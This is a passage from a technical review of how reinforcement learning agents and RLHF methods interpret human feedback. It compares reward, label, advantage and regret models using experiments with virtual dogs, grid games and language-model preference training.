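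In one of the games, an agent searches a maze for treasure. *Pref-GUIDE* hypothesises that people first reward an agent for exploring at all, then penalise the same behaviour once they expect it to head for its target. The mismatched scores described earlier come from a test of this hypothesis, which used an image-recognition network to find short clips that looked alike but were at least 100 time steps apart. The pattern was less clear in a bowling game.

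A careless trainer would produce such mismatches too. The better evidence for drift is that the method did worse without its five-second limit. If the scores varied only at random, the time between them should not matter. So the feedback does change slowly, though the cause could be the trainer's standard, attention or mood.

Each five-second window holds ten consecutive scores. The method compares every pair of them, which gives 45 comparisons, and counts two scores as a tie if they differ by less than 5% of the scale.

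The comparisons train a reward model, r, through the Bradley–Terry formula, a standard way of turning preferences into scores:

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Only the difference between r(A) and r(B) affects this probability. At the garden gate, the early comparison is +10 for the short path against +6 for the long one, and the late comparison is 0 against −4, so both favour the short path. The window excludes the misleading comparison between an early +6 for the long path and a late 0 for the short one. However, the agent has to try both paths within the same few seconds, or at least under the same standard. Once it has settled on one path, its trainer's scores give little information about the other.

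People also differ in how carefully they score. A voting version of the method trains a separate reward model for each of the 50 people, uses all the models to compare everyone's pairs of clips, and trains the final reward models on the share of votes. Agents then practised without a trainer for 15 minutes in the bowling game and 50 minutes in each of the two maze games. In the maze games, the voting version did better than a detailed reward function that experts had written for the task. Training one model on everyone's comparisons without a vote worked better in bowling but worse in the mazes, probably because people's judgements contradicted each other.

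The window removes a standard that the trainer applies to everything they see at the time, but it does not turn the result into a reward. If people judge an action by what will follow from it, the model learns something closer to an advantage, and the agent still sums the model's predictions over time as if they were rewards. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines this mistake for the optimal advantage, which the next section covers.

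### Ratings that only give an order

In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) let trainers rate longer stretches of behaviour as, for example, bad, neutral or good. Their method, R4, uses only the order of these ratings and doesn't fix how far apart the classes are. It takes one stretch from each class, ranks the stretches by the total reward its model predicts, and adjusts the model until the ranks match the ratings. If the model ranks a "neutral" stretch below a "bad" one, both misplaced stretches add to its error.

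R4 also lets the classes change during training. Early on, when nearly everything the agent does is poor, the scale has several grades of poor behaviour, so the trainer can point out small improvements. As the agent gets better, these grades merge into a single "low quality" class, and new classes can be added at the top. Kharyal and colleagues compare this to findings that people recalibrate their internal standards over time. In the gate example, the trainer could first rate the long path as the better of two poor routes and later put it in the lowest class with the flowerbed, without ever having rated it as good.

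In a study with human raters on two simulated robot tasks, R4 outperformed an earlier rating method that sorts predicted totals into fixed bands. But its theory assumes that the trainer has one fixed reward function and never puts a stretch of behaviour in the wrong class. Merging classes helps when the scale shows that the standard has risen. If a trainer keeps the same three labels but starts to expect more from "good", no fixed reward function can satisfy both the old and new ratings.

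### Other signals that change with the learner

Human feedback may not be the only signal with this problem. Bahrpeyma's 2026 framework compares twelve families of methods that adapt an agent's reward during training. It argues that any signal defined relative to the learner's current competence is closer to an advantage than to a stationary reward. The main examples are bonuses that programs calculate for themselves, such as a novelty bonus, which rewards an agent for reaching places it has rarely visited. This bonus shrinks as the agent gets to know those places, much as praise shrinks when a dog masters its route.

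The comparison holds only in part. An agent's advantages average zero in every state, while a novelty bonus is never negative, so an agent that adds up novelty bonuses can increase its total by wandering. Elsewhere in the review, Bahrpeyma more cautiously describes only the human case as established and leaves open whether treating such signals as rewards has made other methods unstable. An experiment could test this by giving the same bonus to one agent as a reward and to another as an advantage.

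A known method adds guidance to a reward without creating loops that the agent can repeat for extra reward. The designer gives each state a number, called its potential, and adds to the reward the discounted potential of the state the agent enters minus the potential of the state it leaves. Potential works like altitude on a walk, where anyone who returns to the starting point has descended as far as they climbed. The potentials can change during training, as long as each added term uses the old potential for the state the agent leaves and the new one for the state it enters.

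Turning arbitrary advice into potentials has proved difficult, however. According to Bahrpeyma, a 2015 method was claimed to do this without changing the best policy, but later researchers proved that it could change it. In their tests, correcting the error removed much of the method's benefit. Their alternative leaves the reward unchanged and uses the advice only when the agent chooses an action, with an influence that fades to zero. Advise similarly avoids the problem by keeping labels out of the reward.

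### When feedback does work as a reward

Several systems have treated human feedback as reward and still learned well. Most of them gave little weight to distant rewards. Knox and Stone noticed that researchers who write their own reward functions rarely use a discount factor below 0.9, while earlier systems that learned from people used values such as 0.7 and 0.75. The chat-room agent Cobot used 0.7. The controller for a prosthetic arm used 0.99, but it made a decision every 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for only about 13% as much as an immediate one.

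Maximising feedback over the long term can work if the task never ends. Knox and Stone repeated their grid experiment, but sent the robot back to the start whenever it reached the goal, so that it kept collecting feedback. The robot generally performed well at every discount factor below 1, including 0.99. They describe this as the first success of this kind with human feedback.

The three-by-three dog grid shows why this helps. With 1 point for each correct step and γ = 0.9, the dog prefers the endless loop, worth 7.0, to going home once. But if the dog returns to the start each time it gets home, it can earn a point at every step by following the correct route. This is worth 10, so the dog prefers it to the loop.

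A far-sighted agent has an advantage over a myopic one here because the trainer can teach it where the goal is instead of every step on the way. If something blocks the usual route, the agent can plan another. Knox and Stone found some evidence for this in two further tests. But the agent's success depended on thorough planning. It did worse, even in the task without an end, when it updated the values of nearby tiles more often than those of distant ones, as Q-learning and many other algorithms do. This is probably because generally positive feedback makes familiar places look valuable before the agent has worked out the goal's value.

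A programmed reward can also keep the agent working on its task. GUIDE adds the trainer's score to the game's own reward at every step. With ten minutes of feedback, its agents reached success rates up to 30% higher than those of the same learning algorithm without a trainer. The 50 trainers had no previous experience with the system. In the two maze games, the agent gained 10 points for reaching its target and lost 1 point for every step. The trainers' scores ran from −1 to 1, so if the program added them without rescaling, even the highest score at every step would only cancel the point lost, and the agent could not make a net gain by moving in a loop.

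These are also the recordings in which *Pref-GUIDE* found similar behaviour with very different scores. GUIDE's agents evidently learned from feedback that was inconsistent over time, so an agent that treats feedback as reward can sometimes learn despite shifting standards. However, GUIDE's agents also received a fixed reward for reaching the target, unlike an agent that learns only from its trainer.

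## Comparisons between behaviours and the regret model

Many systems show a person two short clips of behaviour and ask which is better, instead of asking for a score. Chatbot developers do much the same with pairs of answers. Comparisons seem less sensitive than scores to changes in a trainer's standards, because a trainer who has become stricter is stricter about both clips. Learning from comparisons still requires an assumption about why the person preferred one clip, and the usual assumption is again that feedback reports reward.

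In that theory, people prefer the clip with the higher partial return, which is the sum of the rewards the agent collects during the clip. For two clips σ₁ and σ₂:

P(σ₁ preferred to σ₂) = logistic(partial return of σ₁ − partial return of σ₂)

The Bradley–Terry formula, applied here to sums, uses the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), to turn a difference of 0 into a probability of 0.5 and a difference of 4 into 0.98.

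Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people judge a clip by its regret, meaning how far its actions fall short of the best ones available:

regret(σ) = Σ [V*(s) − Q*(s,a)] = −Σ A*(s,a)

P(σ₁ preferred to σ₂) = logistic(regret(σ₂) − regret(σ₁))

Suppose a dog is five steps from home and loses a point for every step. In one clip it takes two steps towards home, and in the other it takes two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the partial return model predicts that people will choose each clip half the time. The first clip has a regret of 0. In the second, the dog ends up seven steps from home after taking two, so it will need nine steps in total instead of five, which is a regret of 4. The regret model predicts that 98% of choices will favour the first clip, which seems much closer to what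 people would choose.

The two models can also predict opposite preferences. Knox and colleagues describe one clip of a car speeding towards a wall that it has not yet hit, and another of a car that escapes a crash with a scrape. Only the scrape is penalised within its clip, so the partial return model predicts a preference for the car that is about to crash.

### Choices in a delivery game

To see which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues taught workers on Mechanical Turk to drive a delivery van around a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep lost $50. Each move cost a dollar or two, coins earned a dollar, and roadblocks lost a dollar. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

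Cross-entropy loss measures how well each model fits people's answers. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to those answers, so lower is better. Guessing 50–50 every time scores 0.69, the partial return model scored 0.62, and the regret model scored 0.57. These losses correspond to probabilities of about 0.50, 0.54 and 0.57 for a typical answer. The regret model fits better, but neither model predicts individual choices well, partly because people could also answer "same", and no model can score better than 0.69 on those answers.

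Another test depends less on the exact formula. When nothing in the environment is random, a clip's regret is V* at its start, minus its partial return, minus V* at its end. Under the regret model, people should therefore care about how much the van's situation improved, as well as what it earned on the way. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, preferences were correlated with the change in V* (rank correlations of at least 0.3, p < 0.0001), which would not be expected if people only added up dollars.

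The researchers also learned a reward function from the preferences under each model and computed the best policy for it. With about 180 preferences or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving. With roughly 20 to 90, the regret model did so more often, even though the researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons solely to improve the partial return model's results. Without that batch, the partial return model produced policies worse than driving at random.

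The researchers could calculate regret only because all of these people had learned the reward function before they judged anything. In most real uses, nobody can write the reward function down.

### What unlimited comparisons would reveal

Knox and colleagues ask whether these preference models are identifiable. A model is identifiable if unlimited comparisons of clips, made by people who follow it perfectly, are enough to find a reward function with the same best policies as the true one.

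Under the regret model, preferences between clips of behaviour provably reveal which actions are best in every state. Clips made up entirely of optimal actions have zero regret, and no clip can have less, so the most preferred clips are exactly the optimal ones.

Partial return offers no such guarantee. Suppose an agent can play safe for 0 points or take a gamble that yields 11 or −10 points with equal probability. The gamble is worth taking, but it would not be if a win yielded only 9. Someone who always prefers the clip with the higher partial return ranks the clips in the same order in both cases (win, safe, loss), so the agent cannot learn from the ranking whether to gamble. The regret model handles this case because regret depends on the expected value of the choice, not on how the gamble turned out.

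Partial return also has trouble with tasks that can end early. Adding a constant to the reward for every step does not change any preference between clips of equal length, because the constant cancels out. But it can make an agent that hurried to the goal to avoid losing a point per step stay away from the goal to keep gaining a point per step.

These proofs give a reason to want people to follow the regret model, but they don't show that people do. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to get people to follow either the partial return model or the regret model. In one experiment with the delivery game, they showed each clip's partial return or regret beside it, without telling anyone to use the number. Preferences moved towards whichever quantity was shown (p < 0.01 for both).

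Teaching people to calculate one of the quantities also worked, in groups of ten. But when newly taught people then played an unfamiliar game about a spaceship, only the partial-return lessons still had an effect. People taught about regret followed the regret model no better than an untaught group. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue, since regret is harder to calculate and these participants reported more trouble concentrating. Rewording the question also helped, but only for some models in some settings.

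So the way people compare clips depends partly on the interface, which makes it hard to treat the gap between 0.62 and 0.57 as a general fact about human judgement. This still does not justify using the partial return model as the default, because the preferences of people who received no special instruction or information in the original study were closer to the regret model.

### An advantage function in the place of a reward

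Most algorithms that learn from comparisons assume that people's preferences follow partial return. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* shows what these algorithms learn if preferences actually follow regret.

Both formulas add up a quantity g over the steps of each clip and apply the logistic function to the difference between the two sums. Fitting the formula to the data finds the g that best explains people's choices. This g is the reward if people judge by partial return, and the optimal advantage, A*, if they judge by regret. In either case, the programmer calls it a reward and passes it to a second algorithm, which searches for the policy that collects the most of it over time.

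If g is exactly A*, this mistake does no harm. Since A* is never above 0, the most an agent can collect is 0, and it can do so only by taking a best action every time. The best policies are therefore the same as under the true reward, whatever the discount factor. There are also no positive reward cycles, since no reward is positive. The second algorithm is unnecessary because a greedy agent, which picks the action with the highest g in each state, already behaves optimally.

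A learned g has errors, however, and the comparisons do nothing to prevent one of them, a constant c added to every step. As with partial return, the constant makes no difference between clips of equal length. It doesn't affect a greedy agent, because the order of the actions stays the same, but it can change the behaviour of an agent that maximises the sum of g over time. For the dog that loses a point per step, a loop of k steps wastes k points, so its optimal advantages add up to −k. With the constant, they add up to k(c − 1). If c is greater than 1, every loop increases the total and the dog never goes home. If c is far below zero, every extra step lowers the total, and the agent may prefer any quick ending, even a bad one.

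The paper tests this in 1,080 simulated runs on 90 small grids, comparing a greedy agent with one that treats g as a reward. The agents did equally well in all but 75 runs. In 73 of those, the sign of the highest total g around any loop predicted which agent would do better. When that total was positive, the agent that treated g as a reward avoided ending the episode, which was a mistake unless continuing forever was optimal. When it was negative, that agent headed for an exit. In the two exceptions, both agents were close to optimal.

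One repair is to shift g so that its highest value in each state is 0. This removed every difference between the two agents, but the paper advises against it because the shift could change the best policy if people had in fact judged by partial return. It instead recommends extending clips past the end of an episode with steps that earn no reward. These steps determine the constant that the comparisons would otherwise leave open. In 30 grids, they brought the highest values closer to 0, but not all the way.

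Q-learning learned faster from the estimated advantage, mistakenly treated as reward, than from the true reward, because each step's value already accounted for later consequences. This may be why methods based on partial return work as well as they do. The preferences came from a program that followed the regret model exactly, so the experiments show what would happen if people judged this way.

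The paper also reinterprets how developers train chatbots. The standard method fits g to comparisons between single answers, then trains the model to give answers with a high g, ignoring later turns in the conversation. This amounts to setting the discount factor to 0, as TAMER does. That choice is hard to justify if g is a reward, since a conversation has many turns, but it is correct if g is an optimal advantage. The code is the same under both interpretations. The new interpretation makes the method more coherent, but it is not evidence that people who rate chatbots judge by regret.

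### Two yardsticks at the garden gate

Regret sounds like the advantage that COACH relies on, and both compare an action with an alternative. But regret compares it with the best policy, while COACH compares it with the agent's current one. At the garden gate, where the three routes are worth 0, 6 and 10, the two yardsticks give different numbers:

| Route | Optimal advantage, any dog | Current advantage, dog that takes the flowerbed and the short path equally often (V = 5) | Current advantage, dog that takes the short path nine times in ten and otherwise the flowerbed (V = 9) |
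|---|---|---|---|
| Flowerbed | −10 | −5 | −9 |
| Long path | −4 | +1 | −3 |
| Short path | 0 | +5 | +1 |

In the virtual-dog study, trainers praised a step by an improving dog and scolded the same step by a mediocre one. Feedback based on the optimal advantage cannot explain this difference, because the optimal advantage is policy-independent and therefore the same for both dogs. It also cannot explain why a trainer would praise an imperfect action because it is progress. The evidence for regret and the evidence for COACH therefore support different theories, even though both theories use the word "advantage".

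In a comparison, however, all three columns of the table can predict the same choice. When both clips start at the gate and the dog behaves the same way afterwards, subtracting one clip's score from the other's removes V, just as it removes the trainer's current standard in *Pref-GUIDE*. We then can't tell from the trainer's choice which yardstick they used, but the agent learns the same thing in each case.

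The measures give different results when the dog's later behaviour matters. For the dog that tends to jump into the pond, the short path is worth only 3. Suppose each clip ends just after the dog has chosen its path. Measured against the best policy, the short path is worth 10, and the regret model gives it a 98% chance of being preferred. A trainer who judges by what this dog will do next compares 3 with the long path's 6 and chooses the long path about 95% of the time. V also doesn't cancel if the clips start in different places, because the agent may be good at one part of the task and bad at another.

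### Learning a policy without a reward function

If people judge by regret, an algorithm has no need to estimate a reward. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, go straight from comparisons to a policy. They use a version of reinforcement learning that gives the agent a bonus for keeping its choices varied, with a weight α. In that setting, the best policy and the optimal advantage determine each other:

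A*(s,a) = α · log π*(a|s)

Here π*(a|s) is the probability that the best policy takes action a in state s. Putting this into the regret formula, and leaving out the discount factor, gives

P(σ₁ preferred to σ₂) = logistic(α · Σ log π(a|s) over σ₁ − α · Σ log π(a|s) over σ₂)

Training fits the policy to people's choices by making the actions in preferred clips more probable than those in rejected ones. It never adds up advantages as if they were rewards, so the looping problem does not arise. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular way to train language models on pairs of answers, is the special case in which each clip has one step and both clips start from the same state.

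On six simulated robot-arm tasks, the method generally matched or beat one that learns a reward first, and it trained 1.6 times as fast. A program generated the preferences for these tasks using estimated regret. Hejna and colleagues also ran a small test with 100 or 500 human preferences on each of four datasets of simulated walking and hopping. Their method did much better than the best rival method on one dataset, about as well on another, somewhat worse on the third and much worse on the fourth. They suggest that the preferences in the fourth came from a single person who followed a set of rules and may not have judged by regret. That is plausible, but it also shows how much the method depends on people judging by regret.

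The optimal advantage takes no account of who performed the action. Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, argue that this leads the algorithm astray when clips come from agents of different skill. It assumes that every clip shows the best policy at work, so if two agents take the same action and only one of them ends up in trouble, it blames chance. Their remedy is to label each clip with the policy that produced it and to define regret as

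V*(s) − Q^π(s,a)

where π is the labelled policy. At the gate, turning onto the short path has a regret of 7 for the dog that jumps into the pond and 0 for a dog that stays dry. The same action now gets different evaluations depending on the agent, so this is a form of policy-dependent feedback. But it is not the form that COACH assumes. The yardstick is still the best policy, so a dog that switches from the flowerbed to the long path still has a regret of 4 and earns no credit for improving.

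Cho and colleagues tested the method on the same six robot tasks with four kinds of dataset, some of which mixed clips from agents with success rates of 20% and 50%. It beat contrastive preference learning in 22 of the 24 combinations, and a method that learns a reward first in 14. When they guessed where each clip came from instead of using the true labels, performance dropped slightly on the uniform datasets and substantially on the mixed ones. So knowing where a clip came from helps, at least when preferences follow regret, as these were constructed to do.

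Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, apply this idea to text, where the labelled policy is the language model that wrote the answer. With a four-billion-parameter model, their method achieved a length-adjusted win rate of 55% on a standard test of answer quality, compared with 33% for DPO. KTO, which learns from answers labelled individually as good or bad, reached 52% on that test, but it beat their method on two others and led on most of the mathematics tests at this model size.

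Kim and colleagues' results show that the regret formula is useful for training, which could be true however people judge. They also present the results as support for regret as an account of human feedback, but the results can't show this because the training preferences were synthetic or simply ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones.

### Beliefs about what the agent will do next

A person who compares two unfinished clips has to guess how each would continue. The regret model assumes that they know the best continuation and its value. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, object that people often have false beliefs about the environment, which will lead the agent to misread their goals. Suppose a robot is looking for treasure that lies on the right-hand side of a grid, and the person wrongly believes that walking off the left edge brings the robot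 out on the right. So they prefer the clip in which the robot goes left. An agent that knows the grid and assumes the person does too will conclude that there is something valuable on the left.

Marklund and Van Roy's alternative scores a clip by its partial return plus the person's estimate of what will follow. The agent learns the reward and the estimate separately, so the person's false belief affects the estimate but not the reward. They prove that, under their assumptions, the learned reward reflects the person's real goals. The estimate can also include the person's opinion of the agent, since what will follow depends on how well the agent acts.

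Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, replace the optimal advantage with the advantage under the policy that the person believes the agent will have after training. For example, a person might prefer the quick road along a cliff if they expect the car to drive well, and the slow inland road if they expect it to drive badly.

Among studies of comparisons, their experiment is the closest counterpart to the virtual-dog study. One group first watched a simulated car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched no video. Everyone then compared pairs of clips from the same collection. Both cars in a pair drove legally, but one drove faster and the other more cautiously. People who had seen the crash chose the cautious clips more often than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015), although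 the effect was small. Neither group differed detectably from the people who had seen no video.

The result is suggestive but not firm. The analysis included 138 of the 259 participants, and only the answers they were extremely confident about. A crash may also make people more cautious about driving in general, without changing what they think of this car. Dandekar and colleagues reply that the group that saw the crash also wrote more critically about the car's skills. But participants were asked which skills the car should learn, and anyone who has just watched a crash is likely to mention safety.

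Even if people do take the agent's skill into account, this effect differs from the one in the dog study. The dog's history seems to have changed the standard trainers judged the step against, whereas the agent's skill in the driving study would have changed what people expected to happen after the clip. Comparing two behaviours cancels a change in the standard but not a change in what people expect.

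It is also unclear what people should assume about the agent. In a simulation, Dandekar and colleagues trained agents that made random moves at a fixed rate, using preferences from a program whose assumed rate could differ from the real one. When half of the agent's moves were random, training worked better if the program accounted for this than if it assumed a flawless agent, because the preferences based on a flawless agent led the real one too close to a cliff. When only a tenth of the moves were random, assuming a flawless agent worked better.

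The same design would suit language models. Raters could first read a series of either good or poor answers from one model, then all judge the same new pair of answers. Neither Dandekar and colleagues nor Kim and colleagues ran such a test, so their work does not show whether a chatbot's earlier answers affect how people rate its next one.

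## Which reading best explains what trainers do

When a trainer compares two clips, their current standard often cancels out, so comparisons reveal little about it. Feedback on single actions is more informative. The dog experiments are the best test of the reward, label and advantage readings as claims about people, and each reading fails to explain some of the feedback trainers gave.

Communication is a claim about why trainers give feedback, so it does not compete with the other three readings. Evidence that people communicate counts against the reward reading, but it does not help choose between labels and advantages, because "this step is correct" and "this is better than usual" are both messages. In the Tetris study by Knox and colleagues, trainers who thought they were only criticising a recording gave feedback about as often as the others, and agents learned much the same from it.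 This is awkward for the communication reading, because people who tailor messages to a learner should behave differently without one. Perhaps people judge a recording much as they would teach, out of habit. Knox and colleagues also suggest that the agents may have been robust to changes in the training.

### Six findings and three sets of predictions

We can derive predictions from the advantage reading for the virtual-dog study of MacGlashan and colleagues only after assigning values to the routes. Suppose the dog loses 1 point for each move and another 5 for each green tile. The straight route through both green tiles is worth −13, the detour that starts with a step left is worth −7, and the best route is worth −5. If the trainer expects a dog that steps left to complete the detour, the advantage of that step is −7 minus the value of the dog's usual route. This gives +6 for the improving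 dog, 0 for the steady dog and −2 for the degrading dog.

Strictly, though, an action's advantage assumes that the dog returns to its usual policy afterwards. If a bad dog stepped left and then walked back through the green tiles, it would end up with −15, so the step would have an advantage of −2. The trainers' praise for the improving dog fits the advantage reading only if they recognised the start of the detour. They may have, since they had seen examples of each behaviour beforehand.

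Loops give a cleaner test because the prediction doesn't depend on what the dog usually does. If each move always has the same outcome and future rewards are not discounted, the advantage of a step is its reward plus the value of the next tile minus the value of the current one. The tile values cancel around a loop, so the advantages add up to the sum of the rewards. The only result of the six-step loop in the experiments of Ho and colleagues is trampled flowers, so a trainer who reports advantages should give it a negative total.

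| Finding | Reward | Label | Advantage | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step left, improving dog | Same for all three dogs | − | + | + (mean 9.8) |
| Step left, steady dog | Same for all three dogs | − | 0 | − (mean −18.3) |
| Step left, degrading dog | Same for all three dogs | − | − | − (mean −10.8) |
| Correct step by a flawless dog | Same as for a beginner | + | 0 | + (0.43 on a scale from −1 to 1) |
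| Praise for correct steps as the dog improves | Constant | Constant | Falls to 0 | Falls, but stays above 0 |
| Total for the six-step loop, new dogs | 0 or − | + | − | + (1.20) |

The reward reading explains trainers' behavior worst. If feedback were reward, trainers would respond to the dog's step left the same way whatever it had done before, but their responses clearly differed. They would also avoid giving net positive feedback for a loop, but they gave it.

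A trainer who only labelled actions would have scolded the improving dog, just as other trainers scolded the steady one. Labelling also doesn't explain why praise fades over time, although it might fade because trainers get tired.

The advantage reading fits both of those findings better but mispredicts others. It predicts a neutral response to the steady dog, which had the lowest mean of the three. It predicts the harshest response to the degrading dog, but the steady and degrading groups did not differ significantly. It also predicts no praise for a flawless dog, yet trainers in Experiment 2a still gave the loop a total of 0.67 after two perfect days (p < 0.001), although little of that remained by the end of the longer Experiment 2b.

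Of these failures, the scolding of the steady dog and the praise for the flawless one are the most secure.

*Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2020) avoids one of these problems with a variant in which praise means that an action's advantage is zero, measured against the action the agent currently rates highest. Praise for a flawless dog then makes sense, because the dog has nothing to correct. But praise for the improving dog would be a mistake, as it would be if praise were a label, because a better action was available.

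### Three ways to rescue the advantage

Trainers do not seem to report advantages plus a fixed amount of strictness or generosity, though a constant offset like that would do no harm to COACH. The steady dog's step left and the flawless dog's correct step were both habitual, so each had an advantage of about zero. On a common scale from −1 to 1, trainers gave the steady dog's step about −0.37 and the flawless dog's about 0.43, and no single offset fits both ratings.

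COACH still works if the offset varies from tile to tile, so in principle trainers could be strict on some tiles and generous on others. But a varying offset could explain almost any feedback to a dog that always does the same thing on each tile. A simpler explanation is that one habit was wrong and the other was right.

Uncertainty about the policy explains more of the result for the steady dog. Its trainers had already judged the same step twice and may have expected the dog to learn. If they now expected it to take the best route, worth −5, the step left would have an advantage of −2, the same as for the degrading dog. This would explain why the two groups looked alike, but not why the steady dog should do worse.

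Uncertainty alone probably doesn't explain the praise given to the flawless dog. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of a first failure after n successes as 1/(n + 2), which is 1/9 after seven perfect days. In Experiment 2b, praise started at about 0.9. If it had fallen in proportion to the chance of a mistake, starting from near certainty of one, it would have ended near 0.1. If people instead reported the cube root of the advantage, it would have ended at about 0.43, the observed value. But many other curves would fit that value, and nobody chose the cube root in advance.

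A third possibility is that trainers give praise to be polite or to encourage the learner. Cederborg and colleagues describe earlier research in which people were less likely to use the evaluation channel for encouragement when they had a separate button for motivating the learner. So some praise probably isn't evaluation. That could explain saying "good dog" after a week of perfect performance, but not scolding the steady dog. The trainers in Experiment 1a also weren't especially generous overall, since their average response across all the steps on the grid was −0.03.

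### Trainers who reward steps and trainers who reward tiles

Averages can also hide trainers who are doing different things. Ho and colleagues represented each of the 39 trainers in Experiment 1a by their 22 responses to single steps and grouped trainers whose responses were similar. Two large groups emerged:

| Group | Trainers | Pattern of feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Action signalling | 15 | Reward correct steps, punish incorrect ones |
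| State training | 16 | Reward any step onto a permitted tile, whatever its direction |
| Others | 8 | Several smaller groups |

State trainers rewarded a dog for walking backwards, as long as it stayed on the path. Most of them understood the task, since 11 of the 16 mentioned reaching the house when asked to describe the task. Ho and colleagues had not predicted this pattern. They suggest that these trainers may have been teaching the dog to stay on the path before teaching it the complete route, or may have assumed that a dog thinks in terms of path tiles and garden tiles.

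Reading feedback as a fixed label of the optimal action fits the 15 action signallers well and the state trainers badly. The advantage reading can explain part of state training, since a trainer who imagines a beginner wandering at random might praise a backward step for avoiding the garden. But at the top-left corner, the dog can only go forward or back, so going back must be the worse option. A trainer reporting advantages would scold it there, while one rewarding every path tile would praise it.

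State training cannot have been equally common in the virtual-dog study. Stepping left put the dog on a permitted tile, so a state trainer should have praised the step even when the dog was steady. If 16 in 39 trainers had given it the "praise" rating of 25, the rest would have had to average about −48, almost the maximum shock, to produce the observed mean. The instruction to reach the goal quickly may have discouraged state training, or people may use it mainly to teach beginners, which would support the idea that they teach in stages.

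The disagreement among trainers of the improving dog also suggests that they used different approaches. Some may have been judging the step itself and others rewarding the improvement, with hardly anyone combining the two.

People also disagree about what makes a wrong action nearly right. In *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies*, Georgiou, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 36 people score a robot from 1 to 10 as it played the card game Set. The robot had to find the three cards out of twelve that matched under the game's rules. A wrong choice could still include some of the right cards or satisfy some of the rules. Nine people's scores depended detectably only on the number of right cards, seven people's only on the rules, and 20 people's on both.

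A separate linear formula for each person, using only these two features, explained 84% of the variation in their scores on average. This is weaker evidence for policy-independent feedback than it appears. People gave successes an average score of 9.87 and failures 4.20, and that difference alone accounts for about 57% of the variance when all scores are pooled. The robot also tended to get closer to the solution with each attempt, so a trainer who rewarded improvement could look much like one who rewarded closeness. The participants also knew that the robot would not learn during the session, which gave them less reason to raise their standards.

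Their data could still show that the robot's earlier choices affected the scores. Some wrong choices satisfied three of the four rules but contained none of the right cards. The robot made such a choice as its first attempt on two boards, after a run of improvement on a third, and after losing right cards on a fourth. If the scores differed systematically between these cases, a formula based only on the current choice would be incomplete.

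Such differences also appear with other types of feedback. In the study by Kharyal and colleagues, eight people rated recorded stretches of robot behaviour, and some used certain rating classes only once. They also often gave different ratings to stretches that had earned similar programmed rewards. In *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2021) say it is still unclear how to design efficient methods that adapt to feedback from different types of user.

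### Feedback that depends on both policies

Labels compare an action with the target policy, whereas advantages compare it with the current one. A trainer might make both comparisons. Even descriptions of COACH are not entirely consistent about which one trainers make. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* describes the trainer as a critic of the agent's current policy, but also says that COACH treats feedback as a judgement of recent behaviour relative to the trainer's desired policy.

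The simplest mixed model adds a label to an advantage:

f = w · L(s,a) + k · A^π(s,a)

L is +1 if the action belongs to the target policy and −1 otherwise, and w and k set the weight of each part. With w = 0.4, k = 0.1 and the route values above, the model gives the right sign in all four cases below.

In another model, feedback labels an action as right or wrong, but the standard rises as the dog learns. While the dog walks through the green tiles, the trainer is teaching it to avoid them, so the step left counts as right. Once the dog reliably avoids them, the trainer teaches it to take the shortest route, and the same step counts as wrong. A flawless dog still meets the standard, so it still earns praise.

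| Case | Label plus advantage | Rising standard | Observed, from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step left, improving dog | +0.2 | + | +0.20 |
| Step left, steady dog | −0.4 | − | −0.37 |
| Step left, degrading dog | −0.6 | −, same as steady | −0.22 |
| Correct step, flawless dog | +0.4 | + | +0.43 |

The rising standard is a slightly better explanation because it predicts similar responses to the steady and degrading dogs. It also explains state training as an early lesson. But it can't explain why praise fades without some addition, and it is easy to fit a model to four numbers after seeing them, particularly when one comes from a different experiment. I-SABL estimates how trainers use silence, and Georgiou and colleagues fitted a model based on closeness to the solution, but neither model includes both the target and the agent's current policy. Ho and colleagues proposed a model in which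 feedback depends on both correctness and the teacher's belief about the learner's competence, but did not fit it to their data.

Sarin and Cushman (2023), in *Exploring Teaching with Evaluative Feedback*, came closer to testing one. They asked 243 people to help a learner find one valuable object among 64. The objects differed in six features, such as shape and colour, each with two possible values. These teachers knew which object was valuable and rated each of the learner's choices on a five-point scale, which the researchers coded from −2 to 2.

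The learner followed a script. Its first choice had nothing in common with the target, its second had the right shape, and its third had the right shape and colour. The fourth choice always had two correct features, but which two depended on the condition:

| Learner | Correct features in the fourth choice | Mean feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Shape and pattern | −0.27 |
| Incidental | Colour and pattern | −0.93 |
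| Novel | Tone and pattern | −1.32 |

Each of the three choices was worth one point and differed from the target by the same number of features. Teachers who copied the task's rewards or judged by distance from the target would have rated them equally. Teachers who wanted to convey as much new information as possible would have given the highest rating to the novel learner, which had found two new features. Instead, teachers rated that learner lowest. Sarin and Cushman conclude that teachers first establish common ground by encouraging a learner to keep what it already seems to know.

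This feedback depends on the learner's history, so reading it as a fixed label cannot explain it. Reading it as an advantage could explain it, if teachers thought that a learner who dropped a correct feature had forgotten it and now had more left to learn.

However, the learners also chose different objects, whereas the dogs all took the same step. The first correct feature was always shape. If people find shape more important than colour, and colour more important than tone, a fixed measure of similarity would produce the same order. Swapping the features between conditions would settle this. The negative averages also count against politeness as a general explanation, since even the learner that kept the right shape got a slightly negative rating.

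### Contests between algorithms

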